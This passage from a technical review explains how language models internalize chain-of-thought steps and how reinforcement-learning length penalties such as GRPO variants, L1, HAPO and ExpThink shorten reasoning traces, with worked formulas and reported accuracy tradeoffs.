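| 3 | None | Layer 3 learns to compute the answer from layer 2's products of four |

At stage 2, the four pair products disappear from the text, but layer 1 has already learned to compute them. Layer 2 therefore only has to combine two values at a time, just as it would if the products were still in the text. The same happens one level higher at stage 3. In the finished network, each layer computes one level of the tree, and the network gives the answer in a single forward pass.

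Each stage removes half of the remaining results, so there are log₂ k stages. Removing the results one at a time takes k − 1 stages. When k is 8, that is 7 stages instead of 3, and when k is 1,024, it is 1,023 instead of 10.

Huang and colleagues prove that each stage needs only one weight update, on a batch of about n^(2+ε) examples, where ε can be any small positive number. The network then gives the correct answer with high probability and a very small error.

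They also ran an experiment with 30 inputs, 16 of which affected the answer, so there were about 145 million possible sets of 16. A four-layer network trained for 500 updates at each of the four stages. Its error jumped whenever a level disappeared from the trace but quickly fell again, and the network ended with 100% accuracy. In every layer, attention settled on exactly the two values that each result depends on.

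#### What the proof assumes

Huang and colleagues build much of the solution into the network by fixing the part that multiplies two numbers. If a and b are each +1 or −1, their average is 0 when they differ and +1 or −1 when they agree. A fixed function turns 0 into −1 and turns +1 or −1 into +1, which gives the product ab. Training only has to set the attention weights so that they average the right two values.

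The proof also depends on four other design choices:

- **Padding.** When a result disappears from the trace, a zero takes its place. The position remains, so the network can compute the missing result there. Deng and colleagues' method shortens the text instead.
- **A special attention mask.** Each position in the trace can attend only to lower levels of the tree.
- **Fixed gates.** Each layer can write new results only at the positions for its own level. Without this restriction, the untrained layers would average many inputs to about zero, turn that into −1 at almost every position, and drown out the differences that later layers need.
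- **Rounding.** After every update, the training procedure rounds each attention weight to the nearest whole number. Later updates to a trained layer are so small that rounding cancels them, which stops new stages from damaging what the network has already learned.

The gates and the mask set the number of levels in the calculation and where each one belongs. The network still has to find the relevant inputs, but it does not have to learn that pairing them is useful.

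### Why the two theorems agree

Li and colleagues prove that learning gets much harder when steps are missing, while Huang and colleagues prove that a network can learn to work without any steps. These results are consistent because the order of an interaction depends on what the network already has available. The answer to a parity problem with k = 8 is an interaction of order 8 between the inputs, but only of order 2 between the two products of four inputs each. The curriculum removes a result from the text only after a layer has learned to compute it, so the network never has to learn a new dependency above order 2.

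For order 2, Li and colleagues' formula gives m² examples. This almost matches Huang and colleagues' n^(2+ε) per stage, since their context is at most twice as long as the input. With m = 20, three stages would need about 1,200 examples in total, while learning the order-8 interaction directly would need 20¹⁴, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. Both groups adapted their analysis from Kim and Suzuki's work on parity, so the match is not independent confirmation.

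The number of layers also matters. Li and colleagues analyse a one-layer network, which has no later layer that could use a hidden intermediate result. Huang and colleagues analyse a network with a layer for every level of the calculation. A curriculum could not help if the calculation had more levels than the network could fit into its layers.

This account also suggests why Deng and colleagues' training was so sensitive to the speed of removal. If a step disappears before the network has learned to compute it internally, the network must learn a higher-order interaction from a much weaker signal. Removing 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8 could have had that effect, although nobody has measured interaction orders during their training.

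### From parity to pretrained models

Neither theorem covers a pretrained language model, which does not start with evenly spread attention, has feed-forward parts that can learn, and has no gates that assign each layer to one level of a problem. Prior training might make internalization easier by supplying useful intermediate features, or harder by filling the layers with other computations. The proofs don't establish which, so they cannot explain why Phi-3 gained so little from stepwise internalization on word problems.

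Ordinary problems also rarely have a tidy tree structure. Huang and colleagues note that using Log-ICoT on a large language model would require a rule for dividing a trace into stages, and that such a rule is hard to find when the problem's structure isn't known in advance. A bad division could remove a result before the model can do without it.

Even complete written steps don't make every task learnable. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and Shen (2025) trained transformers on symbolic tasks with and without written steps. The steps helped the models generalize sooner, but weren't enough for harder tasks such as finding the items that two lists have in common. If a model can't learn a task with the steps written out, it has no procedure to internalize as they are removed.

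Evidence from pretrained models supports training the hidden states on intermediate results. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds supervision for each hidden step to methods such as Coconut, and it raised Coconut's score by 8.2 points. A GPT-2 model trained this way was more accurate than one trained to write its steps. However, this supervision may not prevent the forgetting that Shen and colleagues attribute to gradual schedules. Huang and colleagues' rounding prevents forgetting in their small network, but ordinary fine-tuning has no equivalent safeguard.

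## How length penalties work in reinforcement learning

In most of the methods described so far, a developer or a program chooses which steps to remove from the training data. Reinforcement learning has no example traces to shorten, so a developer who wants shorter traces changes the reward.

### Comparing rollouts with each other

Most work on length penalties uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues proposed in 2024, or a close variant. For each problem, the model samples a group of G rollouts. Each rollout gets a reward Rᵢ, which in the simplest case is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then computes an advantage for each rollout by comparing it with the rest of the group:

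Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

If one of four rollouts is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three are right, each right one gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73.

Training then favours rollouts with positive advantages over those with negative ones by maximizing the average over many problems of

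(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i, and ρᵢₜ is the current probability of its token t divided by the probability when the model sampled it. Clipping removes any gain from moving ρᵢₜ more than ε away from 1, which keeps updates small. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so training doesn't distinguish useful steps from pointless ones in the same rollout.

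If all the rollouts for a problem are correct, their advantages are zero and the problem has no effect on training. With a length penalty, the rollouts get different rewards based only on their lengths, so problems that the model always solves affect training only through length.

### How length drifts without a penalty

A reward for correctness alone is the same whether a right answer takes 50 tokens or 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out. Traces can still get longer or shorter during training because traces of some lengths reach the right answer more often, as in Wu and colleagues' addition experiments. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the training formula can also change trace length because it divides by the length of each rollout.

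If a wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.58 and 1,000 tokens, each token's share is −0.00058. With 3,000 tokens, the share is only −0.00019. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short wrong ones and, for the same reason, favours short right answers over long ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) adds that on a hard training set, where most rollouts are wrong, this lengthens responses overall until the model solves most of the problems.

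Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation from GRPO and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both versions. At first, responses grew longer as the reward rose under both. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward levelled off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited their length and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter. Some of the growth that researchers had taken as a sign of more advanced reasoning therefore came from the update formula. The team also found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO builds, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it.

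The size of this bias is less certain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong rollouts roughly balance each other within a GRPO update, so the bias is small in GRPO and larger in a variant called GSPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on wrong responses contributes significantly to the bias.

The starting model also matters. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota found that wrong answers became much longer than right ones when they applied GRPO to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but a small model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long traces trained stably. Early in training, the standard deviation of length among rollouts for the same problem was 110% of the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 45% for the other model. Dividing by length gives rollouts more unequal weights when their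 lengths vary more.

### Penalizing long right answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, lower the reward of a right answer when it is long compared with other right answers to the same problem:

R = correct × (1 − α·σ(z))

z = (length − mean length) / standard deviation of length

"Correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the mean and standard deviation cover only the correct rollouts for that problem. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a number between 0 and 1. The weight α (0 ≤ α < 1) sets the strength of the penalty. Because rollouts are compared only with others for the same problem, a hard problem that takes 10,000 tokens doesn't get a larger penalty than an easy one that takes 500.

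With α = 0.4, three right rollouts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens earn:

| Length | z | σ(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.22 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Training with this penalty can make the model less accurate, even though every right answer gets more reward than a wrong one, which gets 0 at any length. If the three lengths are treated as three styles of reasoning, each with its own accuracy, a style's average reward is its accuracy times its reward for a right answer. The shortest style has a higher average reward than the longest as long as it keeps more than 0.69/0.91, or about 76%, of the longest style's accuracy. For example, if the longest style is right 90% of the time, the shortest needs to be right only a little over 68% of the time.

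The weight α limits how much accuracy a model can lose by writing shorter reasoning and still increase its average reward. A correct answer receives a reward between 1 − α and 1, so a short style that keeps less than 1 − α of a longer style's accuracy cannot have a higher average reward. With α = 0.4, shortening cannot increase the average reward if it lowers accuracy by more than 40% in relative terms, and with α = 0.1 the limit is 10%.

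This limit applies only at one point in training, because z shifts as the model changes. Suppose training moves the model to the 1,000-token style and its correct rollouts now have 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens. The 1,000-token rollout, which used to earn 0.91, now earns 0.80. A 500-token style can beat the 1,000-token style with 88% of its accuracy, and a 250-token style could later beat the 500-token style by the same margin of accuracy. Over all three changes, from 3,000 tokens to 250, the model could lose up to 41% of its original accuracy, although a style that lost more than 40% in any single comparison would earn less reward. The group would no longer include the old 3,000-token rollouts, so comparing rewards within it would not show how much accuracy the model had lost.

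Standardizing also removes the absolute size of the differences in length. Correct rollouts of 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 tokens would get the same three rewards as those in the table, so the pressure toward shorter rollouts doesn't weaken as the lengths converge.

Arora and Zanette prove that, in an idealized setting, the best model under this reward still answers every problem correctly. They assume that the model can assign any probability to any response and that each problem has at least one correct response. The best model always gives the shortest correct response. The proof doesn't cover the case in the worked example, where shorter reasoning is less reliable on problems the model hasn't seen.

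#### Why the usual normalization interferes

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can cancel the effect of α. In the example, the rewards have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.089, which gives advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. With α = 0.05, the rewards are 0.989, 0.975 and 0.961, but the advantages are the same. When all the rollouts for a problem are right, a mild penalty therefore creates the same pressure toward brevity as a strong one.

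Arora and Zanette instead subtract the average reward of the other rollouts and leave out the division. When they restored the division, responses shortened quickly and accuracy dropped sharply.

### Target lengths and hard limits

A relative penalty gives the developer no direct control over how long the traces become. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in the prompt ("Think for N tokens") and reward the model for meeting it:

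R = correct − α × |N − length|

With α set to 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. A right answer 3,400 tokens off target therefore gets a lower reward than a wrong answer exactly on target. The penalty also applies to traces that are too short, so this version, L1-Exact, teaches the model to control the length of its reasoning rather than always minimize it. Training started from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and ran for 700 steps, using random targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens.

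A further 120 steps turned the target into a maximum. The reward for this version, L1-Max, is

R = correct × clip(α(N − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

Clipping keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A correct answer that uses the whole budget earns a reward of 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and one that goes slightly over earns less, but still more than 0.

Average length came within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems, but the error was 20–40% on other kinds of tasks. L1-Max scored the same as the same base model trained without length targets, and L1-Exact scored about 1% below that model. With short budgets, L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four mathematics tests while writing about 720 tokens. A Qwen model of the same size with no training in long reasoning scored 41.0% with about 750 tokens.

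A simpler method is a hard limit, which cuts off any rollout at L tokens and gives unfinished rollouts no reward. With a limit of 2,000, correct rollouts of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens both earn 1, and one that needs 3,000 earns 0. A model gains nothing by shortening rollouts that already fit within the limit. But a style that always exceeds the limit earns nothing, so the model gains by switching to any style that fits and is occasionally right, however much accuracy it loses. ThinkPrune, one of the methods reviewed in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026), lowers the limit in stages to give the model time to adapt.

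*FrogNano* (2026), which describes a programming model with 4 billion parameters, uses a gentler length penalty. A successful attempt of n tokens receives a reward of 1 up to an allowance of N tokens and 1 − α ln(n/N) beyond it, so every doubling past the allowance lowers the reward by the same amount, about 0.69α. An attempt that solves the task but reaches a hard limit receives 0.5 instead of 0.

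### Penalties that adapt to the problem

A fixed allowance can be generous for an easy problem and too small for a hard one. The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), from Xiang and colleagues (2025), uses the share of right rollouts as a measure of difficulty:

R = correct − β × length × max(share right, 1/G)

With β = 0.0001 and 16 rollouts, the length penalty on a 2,000-token trace is 0.18 for a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 0.02 for one it solves 10% of the time.

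Other designs remember how short a right answer the model has already found. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, record the length h of the shortest right answer to each problem so far and compare new answers with it using

f = cos(min((π/2) × length/h, π))

The length term f is close to 1 for very short answers, 0 when the length equals h, and −1 when the length is at least twice h. In their main setting, the reward is 1 + max(f, −0.7) for a right answer and min(f, 0) for a wrong one. If h is 500, a right answer with 167 tokens gets 1.87 and lowers h to 167. A wrong answer with 400 tokens gets 0 and doesn't change h. The researchers don't penalize short wrong answers because the model may be exploring a shorter solution that almost works.

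Any right answer still gets a higher reward than any wrong one, but the pressure to shorten answers is stronger than in Arora and Zanette's example. When h is 500, a right answer with 250 tokens gets a reward of 1.71, and one with 500 tokens gets 1. Halving the length from 500 tokens therefore raises the average reward even if the model keeps only 59% of its accuracy.

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of record with a simpler reward. A correct answer earns 1 if it is at most 10% longer than the shortest correct answer so far, and 0.5 otherwise. A wrong answer earns 0. The method also divides each advantage by the number of correct rollouts instead of the standard deviation.

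If only two of a problem's eight rollouts are correct, one short and one long, the short one gets an advantage of 0.41 and the long one 0.16, so training still reinforces both. If all eight are correct and half are long, the short ones get +0.03 and the long ones −0.03. Training therefore reinforces long correct answers on problems the model rarely solves but discourages them on problems it always solves.

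For both records, the shortest correct answer may be a lucky guess. Because the record never rises, the length of that guess sets the target for the rest of training. Huang, Zhang and Cardie note that a mean or median could replace the minimum.

Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, penalize length only when every rollout for a problem is correct. Rollouts up to the median length receive no penalty. Above the median, the penalty rises linearly to 1 for the longest rollout. That rollout earns the same reward as a wrong answer would, but the group contains no wrong answers whose relative score the penalty could raise.

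The table shows how each design would reward the same three right rollouts if the group contained no others.

| Design | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| L1-Exact, target of 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Hard limit of 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ALP, β = 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| HAPO, shortest right answer so far 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
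| ExpThink, shortest right answer so far 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Li, Duo and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All of these formulas count tokens, so deleting a repeated line changes the penalty as much as deleting an intermediate result of the same length. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a method called DeCS that is meant to distinguish redundant tokens from necessary ones. It looks for the shortest opening part of a trace that is sufficient to reach the right answer and penalizes only redundant tokens after it.

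#### Whether to penalize wrong answers

Designs also differ in how they treat wrong answers. Arora and Zanette give every wrong answer a reward of 0, as does ExpThink, whereas L1-Exact, ALP and HAPO can give some wrong answers a lower reward than others. Penalizing the length of wrong answers can do harm when the model never solves a problem. Every rollout is then wrong, so the rewards differ only because of length, and training teaches the model to give shorter wrong answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* cites evidence from Yuan and colleagues (2025) that penalizing the length of right answers alone can make training more stable, but describes the reason as an open question.

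Training may still need to discourage long wrong answers. In *Sample More to Think Less*, Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues sample a larger group of rollouts and train only on selected ones, such as the shortest, instead of using a length penalty. When Nohara and colleagues tried this with the 8 shortest of 16 rollouts, responses became longer than without the filter. They suspect the filter removed the long wrong answers from which the model would have learned not to ramble.

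### What laboratories report

In its *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI applies a length penalty as part of "long2short", a set of methods that use a model with long reasoning traces to improve one with short traces. The long version scored 77.5 on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and 96.2 on MATH-500, a set of mostly easier problems. The short version scored 60.8 and 94.6, so its score dropped far more on the harder test.

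After an earlier stage of reinforcement learning, Naver trained its HyperCLOVA X THINK model with L1's two rewards, using length budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), about 300 steps with L1-Exact taught the model to follow a budget, and about 100 steps with L1-Max then shortened its traces where possible.

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a length reward that combines ALP with Yuan and colleagues' method. The reward applies only when at least two rollouts in a group are correct and the model's success rate is close to the best it has reached on that type of problem. Rollouts could still run to 81,920 tokens. All three developers thus penalize length only after the model has learned to solve the relevant kind of problem, but their reports describe complete training recipes and give little evidence about the effect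 of the penalty alone.

### How much accuracy shorter traces cost

Arora and Zanette trained two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They used 3,200 mathematics problems, eight rollouts per problem and only about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and varied α from 0 to 0.4. The latest version of *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* reports that the 7B model could write 50% fewer tokens with an accuracy loss of less than 5%. The savings depended on difficulty:

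| Test | Fewer tokens | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Up to 65% | 1.7% |
| MATH-500 | Up to 37% | 2.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 16% | 3.3% |

Traces could be shortened most on the easiest problems, with the smallest loss of accuracy. This fits the idea that traces on easy problems contain more unnecessary text.

Part of the saving may not come from the penalty. Arora and Zanette saw shorter responses on MATH-500 and AIME even with α = 0. They suggest that these models had only imitated long traces and had never gone through reinforcement learning, or that the training problems were too easy. HAPO's experiments include the same control, with averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024:

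| Model | Before training | Trained without length reward | Trained with HAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64.1%, 7,710 tokens | 66.0%, 5,674 tokens | 62.2%, 3,937 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 70.8%, 4,764 tokens | 71.6%, 4,355 tokens | 66.3%, 3,205 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 42.5%, 1,681 tokens | 43.5%, 844 tokens | 41.0%, 694 tokens |

Huang, Zhang and Cardie report that training with a length reward made traces 33–59% shorter than those of the original models, with a loss of 2 to 5 percentage points. Compared with models trained without the length reward, traces were 18–31% shorter and the loss was 2.5 to 5.3 points. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, most of the shortening happened without any length reward.

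The same caution applies to ExpThink, whose results look better. After ExpThink training, Qwen3-8B wrote 77% fewer tokens across five mathematics tests, and its accuracy rose by an average of 5.3% relative to the original. On MATH-500, its responses shrank from 5,315 tokens to 756, while accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.2%. But both comparisons are with the model before this training, so reinforcement learning itself may account for the higher accuracy.

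Other results from Bian and colleagues show that there was still a tradeoff between length and accuracy. When they raised the reward for long right answers from 0.5 to 0.7, their 1.5B model improved from 28.8% to 35.8% on AIME 2024 but used about 40% more tokens. When they lowered the reward to 0, which makes the rule a hard limit that keeps tightening, accuracy collapsed, as discussed in a later section.

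#### Soft penalties and truncation

Li, Duo and colleagues, some of whom work at Xiaomi, compared soft penalties with truncation on the company's reasoning model MiMo-7B-RL. They used 113,000 mathematics problems and drew 10% of each batch from problems that the model always solved. One run applied their own penalty only to those problems. Two other runs applied a fixed soft penalty to every problem, starting at 26,000 tokens in one and 18,000 in the other. A fourth run cut off responses at a target length on problems the model had mastered.

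The fixed penalties shortened responses much more slowly. Truncation made training unstable, accuracy fell quickly, and responses became longer on average, many of them with meaningless repetition. The method that penalized length only on mastered problems gave a gradual trade-off between length and accuracy on AIME:

| Training step | Reduction in length | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 points |
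| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 points |
| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 points |
| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 points |

This is evidence against one form of truncation, which the researchers tested as a rival to their own method. Other hard limits may still work. ThinkPrune, for example, starts with a high limit and lowers it slowly, which gives a model more chance to find correct answers within the limit.

The model also gave shorter responses on other tasks, although it had been trained to shorten them only on mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, responses became 35% shorter and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. On a programming test, they became 32% shorter and the score rose by 3.7 points. Li, Duo and colleagues attribute that rise to answers that had previously exceeded the length limit and now fitted within it.

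They also found that much of the shortening disappears once the penalty stops. Fifteen steps of compression shortened the responses of a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by 21%. After 145 more steps of training for correctness alone, the responses were only 10% shorter than at the start. After a second round of both stages, accuracy was more than a point above its starting level and responses were 3% shorter than at the start. If all the deleted text had been useless, rewarding correctness would probably not have brought it back, unless the length bias in the update formula did so.

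### The most accurate length

As mentioned earlier, single answers tend to be most accurate at an intermediate length. Nohara and colleagues found this by training many versions of three models with different methods and penalty strengths. They tested the models on four sets of mathematics problems, and tested one model on two sets of programming problems as well. On AIME 2024, the best penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

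They checked two other explanations on the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Long answers might have failed because they ran past the 32,000-token limit in the tests, but doubling the limit didn't change the pattern. Heavily penalized models might have done worse because they had processed fewer tokens in training, but they still did worse when every version had the same computing time.

Their explanation separates a model's most common answer to a problem from the spread of its other answers. They call the share of answers that differ from the most common one "mode leakage". Beyond a certain length, leakage rose even as the most common answer kept improving.

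An invented example shows how accuracy can fall as a result. Suppose that with medium-length traces, a model's most common answer is correct on 70% of problems, and the model gives that answer in 85% of its attempts at those problems. If all its other attempts fail, a single attempt succeeds 59.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.85). With longer traces, the figures might be 75% and 78%, and the success rate would fall to 58.5%.

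In three of the four cases that Nohara and colleagues examined most closely, leakage was also high at very short lengths, but the most common answer was less often right. Those models had not settled on an answer, whereas the models with the longest traces often favored the right answer but also gave others. A developer who samples many answers and takes the most common can therefore benefit from longer traces than one who samples a single answer.

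On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests, two of the three models kept improving up to the longest traces the researchers tried, without reaching a peak. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 27.4% to 35.6% and Qwen3-4B-Base from 13.3% to 21.5%. Nohara and colleagues suggest that even these traces were shorter than the best length for such hard problems.

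## What is lost when a trace gets shorter

Most length penalties count tokens and ignore what the tokens contain. Whether a shorter trace has coarser steps therefore depends on which parts of it the model stops writing. This invented trace, which solves 2·3·x·5 = 240, contains five kinds of material:

| Line | Text | Kind of content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We need the x for which 2·3·x·5 = 240. | Restatement |
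| 2 | 2·3·x = 48 | Needed result |
| 3 | Perhaps x is 10. But 2·3·10·5 = 300. | Abandoned attempt |
| 4 | That is too large, so go back to dividing. | Backtracking |
| 5 | 3·x = 24 | Needed result |
| 6 | x = 8 | Needed result |
| 7 | Check: 2·3·8·5 = 240. | Checking |

Shortening a trace makes the remaining steps coarser only when it removes results that those steps need. Without lines 1, 3, 4 and 7, three lines remain, and each still takes one division. Without lines 2 and 5, five lines remain, but this longer trace has a coarser step, because the model has to do all three divisions before it can write the 8.

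Checks and abandoned attempts can be useful even though they make a trace longer. Checks catch mistakes, which matters more when steps are large and risky. The model often can't predict which attempts will fail, so an abandoned one may look wasteful only in hindsight. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning improves models that already check their work, backtrack and set sub-goals, while models without these habits struggle to benefit from it.

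How much backtracking helps depends on the task. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) describes small models trained on examples with different numbers of backtracks and then with reinforcement learning. The best examples had no backtracks for Arc-1D puzzles, one for the number game Countdown, and many more for Sudoku. In a preliminary test on competition mathematics, a model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 25.7% after training on examples with one backtrack and 20.8% after training on examples with none.

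Deleting every failed attempt from the training examples may therefore deprive the model of a useful skill. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a version of this in a theoretical setting, where a model that imitates only the shortest paths to a solution doesn't learn to backtrack, but one trained by reinforcement learning with a length penalty learns to backtrack consistently. A length penalty need not eliminate backtracking if backtracking leads to more right answers.

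### Removing predictable steps

Some methods give each step a score and remove the steps with the lowest scores. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, score a step by how uncertain the model was when it wrote it. At each token, the model gives a probability p(w) to every possible next token w, and the entropy is

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

The entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 1 when two tokens are equally likely. A blank line in the trace marks the end of a step, and the step entropy is the sum of the entropies of its tokens.

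The researchers prove that the information a step gives about the answer, beyond what the other steps give, cannot exceed the step's entropy. They conclude that low-entropy steps may be redundant. But the proof doesn't account for the computation done in a step. In the example, 3·x = 24 follows with certainty from 2·3·x = 48, so a model that divides reliably writes it with almost no entropy. Yet if it is left out, the model must do two divisions in the next step instead of one.

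To test the score, Li, Zhong and colleagues had a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write full traces for 50 mathematics problems. They replaced the lowest-entropy steps with a marker for a skipped step, gave the pruned trace back to the model and asked only for the final answer. Accuracy was 74% both with full traces and with 80% of the steps removed. With 90% removed, it fell to 70%, or to 68% without the marker. On 50 problems, those losses are two and three answers.

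Accuracy depended on which steps were removed. When steps were removed at random, it began to fall once 40% were gone, and when the highest-entropy steps were removed first, it fell immediately. In much larger samples, removing the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy did lower accuracy slightly, from 63.7% to 62.2% on a set of about 40,000 problems and from 48.4% to 47.3% on one of about 90,000.

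On MATH-500, removing 80% of the steps cut only 30% of the 7B model's tokens, so the remaining steps were on average roughly nine times as long as the removed ones.

#### Why a pruned trace can still work

The test shows that the remaining text is enough to produce the answer. It doesn't show that the model could have written that text without the missing steps, because the model had the full trace available at the time. If someone deletes lines 2 and 5 of the example afterwards, the model can still copy x = 8 from the lines that remain.

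The model may also do some of the missing work while it writes its answer. Results for QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, suggest this:

| Trace the model received | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 94.1% | 92.4% | 79.1% |
| 80% of steps missing | 93.6% | 91.8% | 74.1% |
| 90% of steps missing | 93.6% | 91.0% | 70.4% |
| No trace | 93.9% | 88.5% | 62.1% |

On GSM8K, the model did just as well without a trace, so we can't use its scores there to tell useful steps from useless ones. The model scored 62% on AIME without a trace, which suggests that it worked through many of the problems in its answer. The token counts for traces leave out that work. Removing 80% of the steps lowered the score most on AIME, where the trace helped most, although AIME has only 30 problems.

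A better test is to train a model to write pruned traces, since it then has to produce the later steps without the missing ones. Li, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on 70,000 such traces. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell from 88.2% to 85.9% with 25% fewer tokens, whereas pruning finished traces had saved 30% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. Some of the missing steps may have helped the model write later ones. The fine-tuning itself could also have lowered accuracy, and a model fine-tuned on the unpruned versions of the same traces would show how much.

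The researchers then used reinforcement learning to encourage skipping. When they rewarded only correct answers and a high share of skip markers, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 51% and traces became 10% longer. They attribute this to the model producing too many markers. They avoided the problem by penalizing excess markers and long responses.

### Removing steps that don't help predict the answer

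Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use the right answer to score each step. Their method, SwAP, divides a trace into chunks of about the same number of tokens, treats each chunk as a step, and calculates how likely the model would be to give the right answer if it stopped there. If ℓₖ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after step k, the gain from that step is

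gₖ = ℓₖ − ℓₖ₋₁

Only 4% of steps raised the probability of the right answer by more than 0.5, and these steps made up a smaller share of longer traces.

SwAP uses these gains during reinforcement learning to divide a length penalty among the steps of a trace. A correct trace that is longer than the median correct trace for the same problem receives a total penalty P, which grows with the excess length. Each step's share of P is proportional to exp(−gₖ/τ), so steps with lower gains receive more of the penalty, especially when τ is small. The table uses invented values with P = 0.5, τ = 1 and a starting log-probability of −3.0.

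| Step | Log-probability after the step | Gain | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.9 | 0.1 | 0.184 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.9 | 0.030 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.203 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.083 |

A step also receives a reward equal to how much it raises the log-probability above its previous maximum. Step 3 receives no reward and the largest penalty.

However, a necessary step can have zero gain. In a parity problem like those described earlier, with four relevant inputs, the product of one pair gives no information about the answer. If a model can reliably multiply only two numbers at a time, writing that product therefore has zero gain, and the probability rises only once the model has also written the product of the other pair. SwAP partly makes up for this by giving each token credit for the rewards of all later steps in a correct trace, but useless steps before a useful one receive that credit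 too.

SwAP raised a 1.5B model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 47.7% to 53.4% and made its traces 64% shorter. A 7B model's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%, with traces about half as long. As with ExpThink, the baselines are the models before reinforcement learning, so the penalty may not explain the higher accuracy. With Laser-D, which adapts its length reward to problem difficulty, the 7B model reached 66.7% using 4,573 tokens, compared with 4,072 for SwAP. On the 1.5B model, SwAP was 2.6 points more accurate than Laser-D. These averages don't show whether SwAP preserved more needed results.

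### Removing words within steps

Arora and Zanette describe TokenSkip, by Xia and colleagues (2025), as a method that removes tokens from traces according to their semantic importance and then fine-tunes a model on what is left. The developer can control how much the model compresses its traces. C3oT, by Kang and colleagues (2024), makes a model write shorter traces through conditional training, in which a signal in the input indicates which kind of output to produce.

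Removing words doesn't have to change the size of a step. "Now we add 4 to 5, which gives us 9" can become "5 + 4 = 9" without losing the result. If the 9 is removed too, the model has to redo the addition internally in the next step.

Removing the wrong words can also make a step unintelligible. When Li, Zhong and colleagues removed the lowest-entropy tokens from a 14B model's traces, accuracy had fallen sharply by the time 20% of the tokens were gone. When they removed whole low-entropy steps instead, accuracy held with up to 40% of the tokens gone. They suggest that a missing operator or common word can make an important step impossible to follow. They did not retrain the model, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that have learned to read and write compressed text.

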